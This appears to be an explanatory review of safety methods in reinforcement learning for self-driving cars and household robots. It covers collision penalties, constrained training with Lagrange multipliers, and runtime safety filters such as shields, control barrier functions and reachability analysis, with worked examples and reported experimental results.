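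One improvement is to penalise danger before it leads to a crash. If the only safety term is a collision penalty, a car can follow 0.3 seconds behind another without penalty until the car in front brakes. Only a handful of the papers that Delavari and colleagues reviewed had a term for the distance to the car ahead. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm and colleagues added a penalty that rises as the car gets too close to others, based on the distance each needs to stop. At simulated intersections with the heaviest traffic, this penalty cut the share of runs ending in a collision from 62.7% to 38.8%.

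Collisions fell sharply, but as a side effect the share of runs in which the car left the road rose from zero to 12.8%, so total failures fell by much less. The reward for the end of a trip was also still lenient on crashes. Success earned up to 50 points and a crash lost at most 50, so on those terms alone a car that crashed on every second trip would score the same as one that stayed parked.

The best evidence that small penalties can work comes from self-play. Sisask and colleagues' reward deducted at most 2 points for a collision at 10 metres per second, and a car could gain that many from waypoints in about 40 seconds of driving. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) lists similar proportions, with 1 point for reaching a goal and a penalty of at most 4 points for a collision at that speed. Yet Gigaflow, the 2025 system whose approach Sisask and colleagues followed, drove more than 3 million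 simulated kilometres between incidents, counting both collisions and departures from the road.

This is possible because the indifference point measures how many crashes a reward would allow, not how many a trained car will have. Keeping a safe gap often barely slows the car, so even a small penalty makes it worthwhile. A crash can also end the drive, so the car loses all the reward it would have earned later. The size of the penalty matters most when safety and progress conflict, such as when a car is running late behind a slow one.

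Gigaflow's figure also comes from traffic in which the policy controlled the other cars. In CARLA, where other software controlled them, the policy hit some vehicles. Sisask and colleagues trained policies about a tenth of Gigaflow's size and call their collision rates too high for real-world use. They think the policies relied too heavily on other cars to cooperate. Human drivers may not cooperate. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

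### Why a huge penalty is hard to learn from

Small penalties can allow too many crashes, but *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) argues that a reward with a huge penalty, such as 10 million or a billion, would be extremely hard to learn from.

A car learning a manoeuvre such as overtaking might receive a reward between −1 and 1 for each trip without an accident, and a penalty of r for an accident. If an accident has probability p, the penalty lowers the average reward by p × r. When this product is tiny, a reckless policy that completes more overtakes can score higher than a careful one. To keep accidents as rare as p, the developer has to make r much larger than 1/p, which means well over a billion if p is one in a billion.

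The trouble is that rewards then vary enormously from trip to trip. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a lower bound on the variance of the reward R:

Var(R) ≥ p r² − (p r + 1 − p)²

The first term comes from the accidents, and the second is the largest possible value of the squared average reward. When r is much larger than 1/p, the bound is close to p r².

Even if r is a billion, the minimum for accidents that happen once in a billion trips, the variance of the reward per trip is about a billion. The standard deviation is about 32,000, although almost every trip earns between −1 and 1. Estimating the average reward to within 0.1 would take around 100 billion trips.

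Training also adjusts the likelihood of each action according to the reward for the whole trip. When a car is learning to follow another, nearly every trip with a one-second gap ends safely and slightly sooner, so nearly all of them shift the policy slightly towards shorter gaps. A single crash then produces a correction millions of times larger, which applies to everything the car did on that trip, including actions that had nothing to do with the crash.

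A common way to steady such estimates is to subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, so that training responds only to whether a trip went better or worse than usual. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this doesn't help much here, because the baseline depends on the same rare accidents and is just as hard to estimate. They add that any method that tries to maximise the average reward needs about 1/p trips before its data include an accident.

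Crashes in ordinary driving are so rare that it is hard to tell which of two policies is safer. Suppose one policy crashes once per million kilometres and another crashes twice as often. If each drove four million kilometres, the first would crash about four times and the second about eight, which is barely enough to tell them apart. Training has to make many such comparisons.

Simulation makes this less hopeless than it was in 2016. One of Sisask and colleagues' policies gathered 630 years of driving experience in eight to ten days on one graphics processor. At an average of 30 km/h, that would be about 165 million kilometres. But a policy that crashed once per million kilometres would still crash only about 165 times over that distance.

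The developer can also stage dangerous situations in a simulator. The requirement of 1/p trips assumes that accidents occur at their natural rate, but a simulator can make the car in front brake hard in every tenth scene. Each staged crash must then count for less, in proportion to how much more often the simulator produces it, to keep the average realistic. This method could greatly reduce the variance, but it requires knowing how often each kind of danger occurs on real roads, and it doesn't help with dangers that the simulator never produces.

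Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead took safety out of the learned part of the system and enforced it with fixed limits (a later section explains how).

### Could the right penalty work?

Knox and colleagues criticise how people have designed rewards, but they do not conclude that a reward can't express safety. They distinguish shaping from true objectives, which are the outcomes people actually care about. If a reward weights both fuel and collisions correctly, avoiding a collision counts for far more than saving fuel. The fuel term should then have a negligible effect on safety, even though it could in principle discourage a car from accelerating out of danger. With correct weights, any trade the policy makes between true objectives would be an improvement overall.

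This is a good reply to the claim that adding comfort or efficiency to a reward must erode safety. It depends on getting the weights right, though, and people don't agree on what a crash is worth compared with a late arrival. Knox and colleagues suggest measuring everything in money. The US Department of Transportation, for instance, valued preventing a death at $11.6 million in 2020. If saving a minute is worth 50 cents to a passenger, a car using that figure should accept an added risk of death of up to one in 23 million to save it. Some people would find that reasonable. But the passenger gains the minute, while the risk may fall on a pedestrian. (The next section covers whether a fixed penalty can do the same job as a limit.)

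Large penalties also cause a problem at the start of training. If an untrained policy crashes on one trip in ten and the penalty is 10 million points, it loses about a million points per trip on average. Staying parked scores much higher, so the policy may learn never to move, and then it can't learn to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. Because the penalty ends at its true value, starting small doesn't change which policy is best.

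Raising the penalty gradually should help early in training, but it doesn't solve the variance problem. By the time the penalty reaches its full size, the policy rarely crashes, so there are very few crashes to learn from and each one has an enormous effect on training. A developer would still need a realistic simulator, a way to produce enough rare dangerous situations, and independent evidence that the trained policy is as safe as the reward was designed to make it.

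Nobody appears to have shown that all this works at the scale of public roads. Knox and colleagues left it to future research to design a driving reward that passes their checks and to show that a car can learn from a reward that passes the main ones. Gigaflow's millions of kilometres were simulated, and they do not test a penalty raised to a realistic value. Sisask and colleagues want to drive on real streets and propose training larger models for longer. They also propose teaching the traffic code explicitly, through additional rewards or human examples, because some of the behaviour they needed did not emerge by itself.

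## How does constrained training keep average harm under a limit?

In constrained training, the developer decides how much harm is acceptable on average, such as one second of tailgating per trip, and training adjusts the penalty for that harm until the policy stays within the limit. With a fixed crash penalty, the developer has to guess how many points to deduct for a crash and then find out how often the trained car crashes.

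### The constrained Markov decision process

Most research on such limits uses the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book of that name. As in an ordinary Markov decision process, the machine's next situation depends only on its current one and the action it takes. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the problem in essentially this form:

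maximise J_R(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r_t ]  subject to  J_C(π) = E[ Σ γ^t c_t ] ≤ d

Here π is the policy, r_t and c_t are the reward and cost at step t, and d is the limit. E means the average over the trajectories the policy produces. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, which makes later steps count for less. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit.

Discounting is mathematically convenient but awkward for safety. With γ at 0.99 and ten steps a second, tailgating half a minute into a trip counts about a twentieth as much as tailgating at the start. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a rule that allows at most two lane changes in ten seconds, which is hard to express as a discounted sum. The paper instead adds up the cost over a fixed number of steps. The examples below also leave out the discount and count the cost per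 trip.

### How training sets the penalty

The usual way to solve a CMDP is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into an adjustable penalty:

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π:  J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the number of points the policy loses for each unit of cost. Training alternates between two steps. It improves the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning with the current λ, then measures the average cost and updates the multiplier:

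λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_C − d))

The penalty weight λ rises while average harm is over the limit and falls while it is under, and α sets how fast λ changes. The weight can't go below zero, because the policy would then be rewarded for causing harm.

Suppose a car can follow traffic using one of two policies. The fast policy earns 10 points per trip but spends 2 seconds below the minimum gap. The slow policy earns 4 points and never goes below it. The limit is 1 second per trip. The penalty per second, λ, starts at zero, and its step size, α, is 0.4. At first the fast policy wins by 10 points to 4. It exceeds the limit by one second, so λ rises by 0.4 each round and reaches 3.2 after eight rounds. The fast policy then scores only 10 − 2 × 3.2 = 3.6, and the slow one wins. The slow policy is one second under the limit, so λ drops to 2.8 and the fast policy wins again. From then on the two policies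 alternate, and the car averages one second of tailgating per trip.

Real training changes a neural network gradually instead of jumping between two policies, so the swings are usually smoother. Even so, *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) lists oscillation among the Lagrangian method's well-known limitations. The car also broke the limit for eight rounds before the penalty was large enough to stop it. Achiam and colleagues point out that the method offers a policy within the limit only once training has settled, and doesn't guarantee that earlier policies will stay within it.

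### Why a fixed penalty is not the same thing

The best solution to the example uses the fast policy on half the trips and the slow policy on the other half. This mixture averages 7 points and exactly one second per trip. No fixed penalty makes it the only best choice. With a penalty of w points per second, the fast policy scores 10 − 2w, the slow one scores 4 and the mixture scores 7 − w. The fast policy is best if w is below 3, and the slow one is best if w is above 3. At 3, all three score 4, so the penalty doesn't favour the mixture over the fast policy, which breaks the limit.

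Suppose arriving early becomes more valuable and the fast policy earns 12 points. With the old weight of 3, it scores 6 against the slow policy's 4, so training picks it, and the car tailgates for two seconds per trip. Under a constraint, λ would rise to around 4 and the half-and-half mixture would still be best. The developer wouldn't have to change anything, because the limit is set in seconds of tailgating and doesn't depend on how many points a fast trip earns.

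A choice between just two policies is arguably artificial, and a fixed penalty can do the job of a limit when the car has a continuous range of options with diminishing returns. Suppose the car can have any average tailgating time c from 0 to 2 seconds, and its reward is 4 + 6c − 1.5c². The rewards at 0 and 2 seconds are the same as before, but each extra moment of tailgating adds less than the last. A penalty of 3 points per second then gives a score of 4 + 3c − 1.5c², which is highest at exactly one second. But the developer has to know that 3 is the right penalty, and the right penalty changes with the traffic, the reward and the car's abilities.

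In practice, the right penalty weight can be hard to find. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle and penalized it for leaving a narrower safe area. With a weight of 1, the robot earned a high reward but also an enormous penalty, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

Kalweit and colleagues had similar trouble with lane changes on a simulated motorway. They tried 50 combinations of weights for each of two kinds of penalty. Every combination produced either a fast car that often broke the rules on keeping right and changing lanes, or a slow car that rarely did. (A separate check blocked unsafe lane changes throughout, so these violations were not collisions.)

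### Staying near the limit during training

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimization (CPO) to keep every policy within or near the limit throughout training, not only at the end. At each update, the algorithm uses a batch of trajectories from the current policy to estimate how small changes to the policy would affect its reward and cost. It then makes the change with the highest predicted reward that keeps the predicted cost within the limit and the action probabilities close to those of the current policy. If no change that small meets the limit, the update only reduces the cost.

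The policy has to change slowly because the estimates of reward and cost are reliable only near the current policy. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that these estimates match the true reward and cost, and their slopes, at the current policy. CPO also recalculates the penalty at each update, so it doesn't rely on a multiplier that rises gradually.

Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far the cost can exceed the limit after an update:

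J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the maximum allowed difference between the old and new policies, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any situation, from taking one action with the new policy instead of the old. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the second term is about 1,400 times ε. Even if ε were only 0.01, a limit of 1 would guarantee only that the cost is no higher than about 15.

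CPO did better in experiments than this bound suggests. In simulated tasks with three kinds of robot, it held the cost close to the limit during training. The Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit, but often overshot or overcorrected before that. Under the Lagrangian method, for example, the four-legged robot roughly kept to its limit until it learned to run, after about 350 updates, and its cost then rose faster than the multiplier could. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within its limit, but could substantially reduce its reward.

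CPO still exceeded the limit slightly. Achiam and colleagues then also counted the predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe state toward the limit. This added a margin and almost eliminated the excess.

### What an average hides

A robot can keep its average harm under a limit and still occasionally do severe harm. If brushing someone's sleeve counts as 0.1 units of harm and breaking a wrist counts as 10, a robot that brushes a sleeve on every attempt has the same average as one that breaks a wrist on one attempt in a hundred and does no harm on the rest.

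One response is to limit the average harm over only the worst attempts, a measure called conditional value at risk. *TRC* (2023) builds this measure into a method similar to CPO. Over the worst 5% of attempts, the robot that brushes sleeves still averages 0.1, while the one that breaks wrists averages 2. A limit of 1 would allow only the robot that brushes sleeves. But a robot that broke a wrist once in 10,000 attempts would average just 0.02 over its worst 5%, and would pass. The developer can average over a smaller fraction, but training then has fewer attempts to learn from, since the worst 0.01% of a million attempts is only a hundred.

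Another response is to apply the limit in each situation. During training, Kalweit and colleagues removed every action that would break a rule at that step, and calculated the value of the remaining actions assuming that the car would keep obeying the rules. They use a choice between two routes to show why the rules have to apply during training. One route is worth 3 points but passes through a forbidden state, and a car that turns back just before that state can get only 1 point. The other route is safe and worth 2. A car given the rule only after training heads for the 3 points and ends up with 1, while a car trained with the rule takes the route worth 2.

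In a motorway simulation, a car trained with the rules drove fast and broke none of them. A car trained without the rules, then made to obey them, never left its starting lane. Training with the rules requires a formula for which actions break them, and that formula is easier to write for keeping right than for handling a glass.

Tayal and Nambi's approach is to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from where it is. They define the safety value of a situation s as

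V(s) = max over π of min over t of γ^t ℓ(s_t)

where ℓ is a safety margin that is positive in safe situations and negative in violations. The formula takes the worst moment on the best available course. Because it doesn't add the moments up, a hundred safe seconds can't make up for one collision. A car can also have a negative value before it has hit anything, for example if it is so close to a stopped truck that even full braking would be too late. (The idea comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which the next section explains.)

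### Robots trained under a limit

The largest robot experiments use vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot movements. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the Lagrangian method to a VLA that had already learned household tasks by imitation. The model was then trained in simulated homes drawn from a set of 150,000, where the robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. Each violation, such as bumping into things in a tight corner, hitting something it had seen earlier, or touching a hot stove, counted as one unit of harm.

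Zhang and colleagues compared their constrained model with the same kind of model trained only to succeed, and with one that had the costs subtracted from its reward as a fixed penalty. The table shows the success rate and average cost per attempt they report.

| Task | No safety training | Fixed penalty | Limit on average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 86.5%, cost 1.9 |
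| Pick up an object | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5%, cost 43.4 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

Across the three tasks combined, training with the limit cut the robot's harm score by 83.58% compared with no safety training, and the robot succeeded slightly more often. The constrained robot also stayed fairly safe on impossible tasks, with an average harm score of 2.2, compared with 71.7 for the robot without safety training, which kept bumping into things.

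Zhang and colleagues add that constrained training eliminated attempts with a cost above 10. This probably applies only to the easier tasks, because the average on the hardest task was 8.1, which would be unlikely if no attempt exceeded 10.

The hazards in the training scenes mattered as much as the algorithm. When Zhang and colleagues used the same method to train the robot in simple one-room scenes without the hazards, its cost for finding objects was 5.0 instead of 1.9. This was slightly worse than the result of training with a fixed penalty in scenes that had the hazards.

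*SafeDojo* (2026) describes doing the trial and error without a physical robot or a conventional simulator. A video model predicts what the robot's camera would see after each series of movements. One network scores the predicted images for success, and another estimates the chance of touching an obstacle. The Lagrangian method then trains the policy on these imagined attempts. The video model learned from simulated recordings, half of which contained collisions, so its training required no recordings of a real robot hitting anything.

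Each policy then made ten attempts at each of five tasks on real robot arms, such as putting bread in a toaster, with a box in the way. The SafeDojo policy completed 38 of its 50 attempts, 35 of them without touching the box. A policy trained with SafeVLA's method completed 18 without touching it. A third policy, trained in a video model without a safety cost, completed 33 but touched the box in 22 of them. Fifty attempts per policy is a small test, but the differences are large.

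SafeDojo's advantage over SafeVLA was smaller in simulation. With obstacles in the same places as in training, SafeDojo completed 53% of attempts safely, compared with 45% for SafeVLA's method. With obstacles in new places, both completed about 50% safely.

### Does the adjustable penalty make the difference?

Zhang and colleagues tried several fixed penalties in place of the adjustable multiplier. None of those that kept average harm within the limit succeeded as often as the adjustable multiplier. This supports the argument for a constraint, but *SafeDojo* reports a less favourable result. On the one simulated task used for this comparison, the safe success rate was 48% with the adjustable multiplier and 46% with a fixed one, a difference that could easily be chance. The fixed multiplier had a higher overall success rate, 68% compared with 60%.

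The likely reason is that SafeDojo's multiplier had little time to adjust. Training used only 20 to 100 policy updates, with a step size α of 0.05. If the average cost exceeds the limit by 0.1, each update raises the multiplier by 0.005, so 20 updates raise it by only 0.1. Safe success therefore depended heavily on the multiplier's starting value: it was 38% when the multiplier started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. A developer who has to search for the right starting value is still choosing a penalty by hand.

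Tayal and Nambi raise the more basic objection that a Lagrangian penalty applies everywhere, so it can make a robot overly cautious even where there is no danger. Their system, ShieldVLA, optimises only the task reward where the estimated safety value is above a threshold. Elsewhere, it trains the robot only to return to safety. An adjustable weight sets how strongly training pushes the robot towards safety, but has no effect above the threshold.

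ShieldVLA did substantially better than SafeVLA on five simulated tasks. The share of attempts in which the robot reached its goal without any violation was 13 percentage points higher on average. The paper also reports 57% less cumulative safety cost on average, although its results for the individual tasks show reductions from 21% to 74%, with an average of 47%, or 55% if the costs are added together before calculating the reduction.

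In a further test on a small wheeled robot, SafeVLA had a safety cost of 14.6 and a success rate of 34%. Using ShieldVLA's safety estimate as an ordinary Lagrangian penalty reduced the cost to 7.8 but left success at 33%. Switching between reward and safety reduced the cost slightly further, to 6.9, and raised success to 54%. On this robot, most of the reduction in harm came from the better safety estimate, while switching mainly raised the success rate.

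### Preference training against a limit in driving

Few driving studies compare preference training directly with a constraint. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Zhuang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in the CARLA simulator. In one test, the car had to stay close behind a lead car that travelled at up to 8 metres per second and braked without warning. In the other, it had to turn left across traffic that didn't give way.

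For preference training, three people compared 2,000 pairs of two-second clips in about ten hours, and Zhuang and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on their choices. For constrained training, they used the Lagrangian method to limit collisions. They trained five policies with each method and tested them in a different simulated town. The driving score, out of 100, is based on the share of the route completed and is reduced for collisions.

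| Test | Preference training | Lagrangian method |
|---|---|---|
| Following a car that brakes suddenly | 66 ± 39 | 35 ± 34 |
| Left turn | 49 ± 28 | 32 ± 22 |

Preference training scored higher in both tests, but the spread was so wide that five policies per method can't establish that it is better. (The method the study was mainly about, a reward based on predictions of drivers' brain responses to sudden braking, scored 79 and 57.)

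The preference model also seems to have been one part of a reward that subtracted 100 points for a collision and encouraged a good following gap, so the comparison wasn't between preferences and safety rules. The raters had an advantage that most raters of driving clips lack, because the lead car in this scenario braked every few seconds and even short clips could show what happens to a car that follows too closely.

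The driving score trades safety against progress. Each collision multiplies the score by 0.6, so a car that crashes after 90% of the route scores 54, while one that covers half the route without a collision scores 50. The preference-trained car led mostly because it got further. In the following test, it completed 73% of the route on average and scored 0.80 out of 1 for avoiding collisions, compared with 44% and 0.72 for the constrained car. These results don't show whether the constrained car met its limit, which was the method's aim.

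### Who decides what counts as harm

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) limits only the costs that someone has defined. Zhang and colleagues chose five kinds of violation and gave each a cost of 1, so knocking over an egg counted the same as knocking over a knife. They accept that real use would require weighting violations by severity, and that the weights would depend on the setting, since broken glass is worse in a laboratory than in most homes.

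To check whether the robot had learned more than the five rules it was trained on, the researchers used GPT-4 to find other kinds of unsafe behaviour in recordings, such as hitting walls and getting stuck in doorways. The constrained robot had a cost of 0.5 on these, compared with 11.1 without safety training. But in each new category, at least 95% of the violations also broke one of the original five rules, so the test gives little evidence about harms that those rules missed.

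Zhang and colleagues also chose the limit for convenience. They set it at 20% of the violation rate that the robot without safety training had settled at, or about 2.3 violations per attempt at finding objects. This is a sensible way to compare algorithms, but it isn't based on how many collisions a household would accept.

Learning the cost from images reduces the work without removing the choices. SafeDojo's safety network learned only whether the robot touched an obstacle, so it treats a gentle touch and a violent blow alike. ShieldVLA uses a vision-language model to rate each camera image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room there is to manoeuvre. People wrote most of the questions and set their weights by hand, with 5 for closeness and 3 for room. (A later section covers Safe RLHF and other methods that learn costs from human judgments.)

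The cost in the car-following example has the same problem. It counts the seconds a car spends less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, so ten seconds at a 1.4-second gap add ten times as much as one second at a 0.3-second gap, although the single second is far more likely to end in a crash. Giving smaller gaps more weight would be better, but the developer would have to decide how much more.

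### Harm that remains after training

Even a well-chosen limit applies only to the conditions in which training measured the cost. When Zhang and colleagues changed the colours in their simulated homes, the robot's cost for finding objects rose from 1.9 to 3.1, and changing the lighting raised it to 2.5. Both exceed the limit of about 2.3 that the robot had met in training.

Training in *SafeDojo* limited the average of the 16 highest contact probabilities that the safety network predicted in each imagined attempt, without measuring actual harm. On one simulated task, this average was 0.101, about half the limit of 0.2, but the robot still hit an obstacle in 28% of test attempts. *SafeDojo* cautions that meeting the limit on predictions does not establish that the robot meets the original limit on harm in use.

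ShieldVLA reduced violations further but was far from eliminating them. In its best environment, the robot reached its goal without a violation in 68% of attempts, and in the hardest household task it had an average cost of 5.5. Despite its name, ShieldVLA has no separate component that checks actions while the robot is running. *VLSA* (2025) makes the same criticism of SafeVLA. The multiplier affects the policy only during training, so nothing stops a deployed robot from carrying out an unsafe action that the policy selects.

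## How do safety filters stop a single unsafe action?

A safety filter checks each action while the robot is running, which constrained training doesn't do. It sits between the policy and the motors and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. The filter doesn't depend on how an action is generated, so the same filter can work with a neural network, a hand-written program or a human operator. But it must predict what the action will lead to.

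Prediction matters because an action can make harm unavoidable well before it occurs. The main designs differ in how they determine which actions still leave a way to stay safe.

### Shields built from logical rules

A shield is a filter built from logical rules. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) expresses these rules in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold always, at the next step or eventually. One of its examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

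The developer writes down these rules and a rough model of how the water level can change. Software turns them into a game between the controller, which opens or closes the valve, and an imaginary opponent, who picks any change in level the model allows. The software finds every position from which the opponent can force the tank to overflow or run empty. The shield blocks any action that could lead to one of those positions.

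The resulting shield stops the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres, so opening the valve at 94 could fill the tank to the brim. The software computed this limit, which nobody had written into the rules, in less than a second from a game with 602 positions.

Following a car could be modelled as a similar game, with the lead car as the opponent. But with 100 possible gaps and 40 possible speeds for each car, the game would have 160,000 positions, and adding a third car would make it 640 million. Alshiekh and colleagues keep the game small by modelling only what the rules depend on. In their driving example, a simulated car learned to go round a block, and the shield's only input was which side of the car was close to a wall. The shield took two seconds to compute. The car never crashed with the shield, while a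 car that learned without it was still crashing at the end of training.

### A limit on each action

A control barrier function avoids listing positions by using a formula for the safety margin. The function, h, is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In its simplest form, the condition in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) is

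dh/dt ≥ −γh

where dh/dt is how fast the margin is changing and γ is the barrier rate, which the developer chooses. The margin may shrink, but the less of it remains, the more slowly it has to shrink.

Suppose a car must stay at least 1.4 seconds behind the car in front. It is travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 30 metres, and the lead car is holding a steady 18 m/s. The required distance is 1.4 × 20 = 28 metres, so h is 30 − 28 = 2 metres.

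The gap is closing at 2 metres per second. Accelerating also raises the required distance, by 1.4 metres per second for every 1 m/s² of acceleration, a. The margin therefore changes at a rate of

dh/dt = −2 − 1.4a

With a barrier rate of 0.5 per second, the margin may shrink by at most 0.5 × 2 = 1 metre per second. So −2 − 1.4a must be at least −1, which means a can be at most −0.71 m/s² and the car has to brake at least gently.

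If the policy selects an acceleration of +1, the filter replaces it with −0.71, the nearest action that meets the condition, but it does not change a selection of −1. With a gap of 40 metres, the limit would be +2.86, so the policy could accelerate at +1. If the policy kept selecting +1 from the original position, the filter would slow the car towards 18 m/s and a gap of 25.2 metres, which is 1.4 seconds at that speed.

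Finding the nearest allowed action is easy for a car that only brakes or accelerates. A robot arm moves in several directions at once, so the filter solves a quadratic program, a small optimisation that finds the allowed action with the smallest squared difference from the policy's action. Computers solve these programs so quickly that controllers based on them have run 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale-model cars.

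The filter can leave other aims to the controller underneath. In *Safety-Critical Traffic Control by Connected Automated Vehicles* (2023), for example, that controller smooths traffic flow but doesn't always keep a safe distance, so the filter changes its commands as little as possible to maintain one. The 2016 paper combines safety and performance in one optimisation, which can relax a performance goal, such as holding a set speed, but must always meet the safety condition.

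The barrier rate is partly a matter of taste. In the example, a rate of 0.1 would require braking at 1.29 m/s², while a rate of 2 would allow acceleration of up to 1.43 m/s². If the brakes are strong enough, all of these rates keep the car at least 1.4 seconds behind the one in front, but a low rate makes it brake earlier. A developer could reasonably learn the rate from passengers' preferences and keep the 1.4-second minimum fixed.

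The condition is useful even when the car is already too close. If a van travelling at 20 m/s cuts in 0.8 seconds ahead, the gap is 16 metres and h is −12. The margin then has to grow by at least 6 metres per second, so the car must brake at 4.3 m/s² or more. The required braking eases as the gap recovers.

But the formula may require harder braking than the car can manage. If the vehicle 30 metres ahead is stationary, the formula requires 13.6 m/s², and an ordinary car on a dry road manages about 8. No available action meets the condition, although the car could still stop in 25 metres. A better function would take the braking distance into account. Finding such a function can be difficult, and the 2016 paper warns that its general method for machines whose controls affect the margin only indirectly may fail when those controls have limits.

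### The point of no return

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability takes the limits of the brakes into account from the start. It computes the states from which the machine can still avoid harm, using the kind of safety value that ShieldVLA used in training. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give the basic equation as

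V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(next state) }

The value V is the smaller of the current safety margin, ℓ(s), and the best value the machine can reach with its next action. A computer applies this equation to every state repeatedly until the values stop changing. If V is negative, the machine can no longer avoid harm.

A car that approaches a stationary truck at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. If the margin is the distance to the truck, the value V is that distance minus 25. At 30 metres, V is 5, and the car can stop 5 metres short of the truck. At 20 metres, V is −5, and the car will hit the truck even under full braking, although the impact is still more than a second away.

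A filter can let the policy act as long as the next state has a value above a small threshold. Otherwise, the filter switches to the action that leads to the highest value. This gives the policy as much freedom as possible, but the switch can be late and abrupt.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation. If each quantity can take 100 values, a problem with three quantities has a million states and one with six has a trillion, so exact calculation is practical only for simple machines.

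### A simple controller in reserve

The simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, needs much less computation. It pairs a complex controller that performs well but is hard to verify with a simple one that engineers have verified. A monitor hands control to the simple controller while it can still keep the machine safe. In a car, the complex controller might be a learned policy and the simple one might brake to a stop in its lane. The monitor then has to check only whether braking would work, not every possible way out. The price is that it may intervene when the car could have steered around the danger. (Responsibility-sensitive safety can supply the condition for switching, as the next section explains.)

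Fighter aircraft already have safety filters that roll the wings level and pull the aircraft up when they predict a collision with the ground. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) argues that switching completely to a backup manoeuvre can be disruptive for an aircraft flying close to its limits. The paper's system, Guardrails, predicts the path the aircraft would take under the backup manoeuvre and finds the smallest safety margin along it. It also checks that the path ends in a state where the aircraft can remain safe. As the aircraft nears the edge of the safe region, Guardrails gradually mixes more of the backup manoeuvre into the pilot's commands.

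Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights. In every test, it kept the aircraft within limits on altitude, acceleration and flight area, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. This is strong evidence that such filters can work on a fast, full-sized machine. But engineers have good models of how an aircraft flies, and altitude is easy to measure. A household robot has neither advantage when it has to avoid spilling an open bag of sweets.

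### Adding a filter to a robot that follows instructions

*VLSA* describes a filter called AEGIS that developers can add to a vision-language-action model without retraining it. A separate vision-language model uses the instruction and a view of the scene to identify the most important obstacle, such as a red milk carton. An object detector finds that obstacle in the image, and depth cameras measure its position and shape. The system encloses the obstacle in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, and the robot's gripper in another. It builds a control barrier function from the distance between the two ellipsoids.

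The filter limits the rate at which this distance can shrink to ten times its current value per second. The robot acts 20 times a second, so the gripper can close up to about half of the remaining distance in one step. Solving the quadratic program takes only 0.36 milliseconds per step.

The researchers tested AEGIS in 1,600 simulated attempts at household tasks, with obstacles near the target object or in the robot's path. With full control of the gripper's movement and rotation, the unfiltered robot avoided collisions in 17.1% of attempts. AEGIS raised this to 68.9%. It also raised task success from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because a robot that knocks things over can block its own way to the target.

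On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%, even though collisions became much rarer. Avoiding obstacles sometimes moved the arm into positions that were rare in training, such as unusually high ones, where the policy behaved erratically. The researchers also ran two tasks on a real arm, but the paper gives no collision rates for them.

About 31% of the attempts filtered by AEGIS still included a collision, even though AEGIS comes with a proof that the gripper will not hit the obstacle. The proof assumes that the system has picked the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids fully enclose both the gripper and the obstacle. But the system sometimes chose the wrong obstacle, misjudged its position or discarded measurements from its edges. The filter also protects only the gripper, so another part of the arm can hit something. *VLSA* reports that h stayed positive as the robot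 approached an obstacle, but h measures the distance to the estimated ellipsoid, so it can stay positive while the robot hits a part of the obstacle outside that ellipsoid.

### Filters learned from camera images

There is no convenient formula for how close a bag is to spilling, so Nakamura and colleagues trained a filter on camera images. They used a world model, which predicts the results of actions much as SafeDojo's video model does. The world model works with a compressed description of the images, known as a latent state, so researchers call this a latent safety filter.

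People first label recorded images by whether they show a failure. A classifier trained on these labels supplies the margin ℓ in the reachability equation. Reinforcement learning then estimates V by trying actions in the world model, which avoids further spills on a real table. While the robot runs, the world model predicts the result of the policy's next action, and the filter replaces the action if the estimated value is too low.

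In one simulated test, the robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one 28-step example, the classifier detected the failure only at the end, when the neighbouring blocks had fallen, but the value function predicted it at step 14, when they began to tip. Across 50 attempts, the filter reduced the share in which a block fell from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%.

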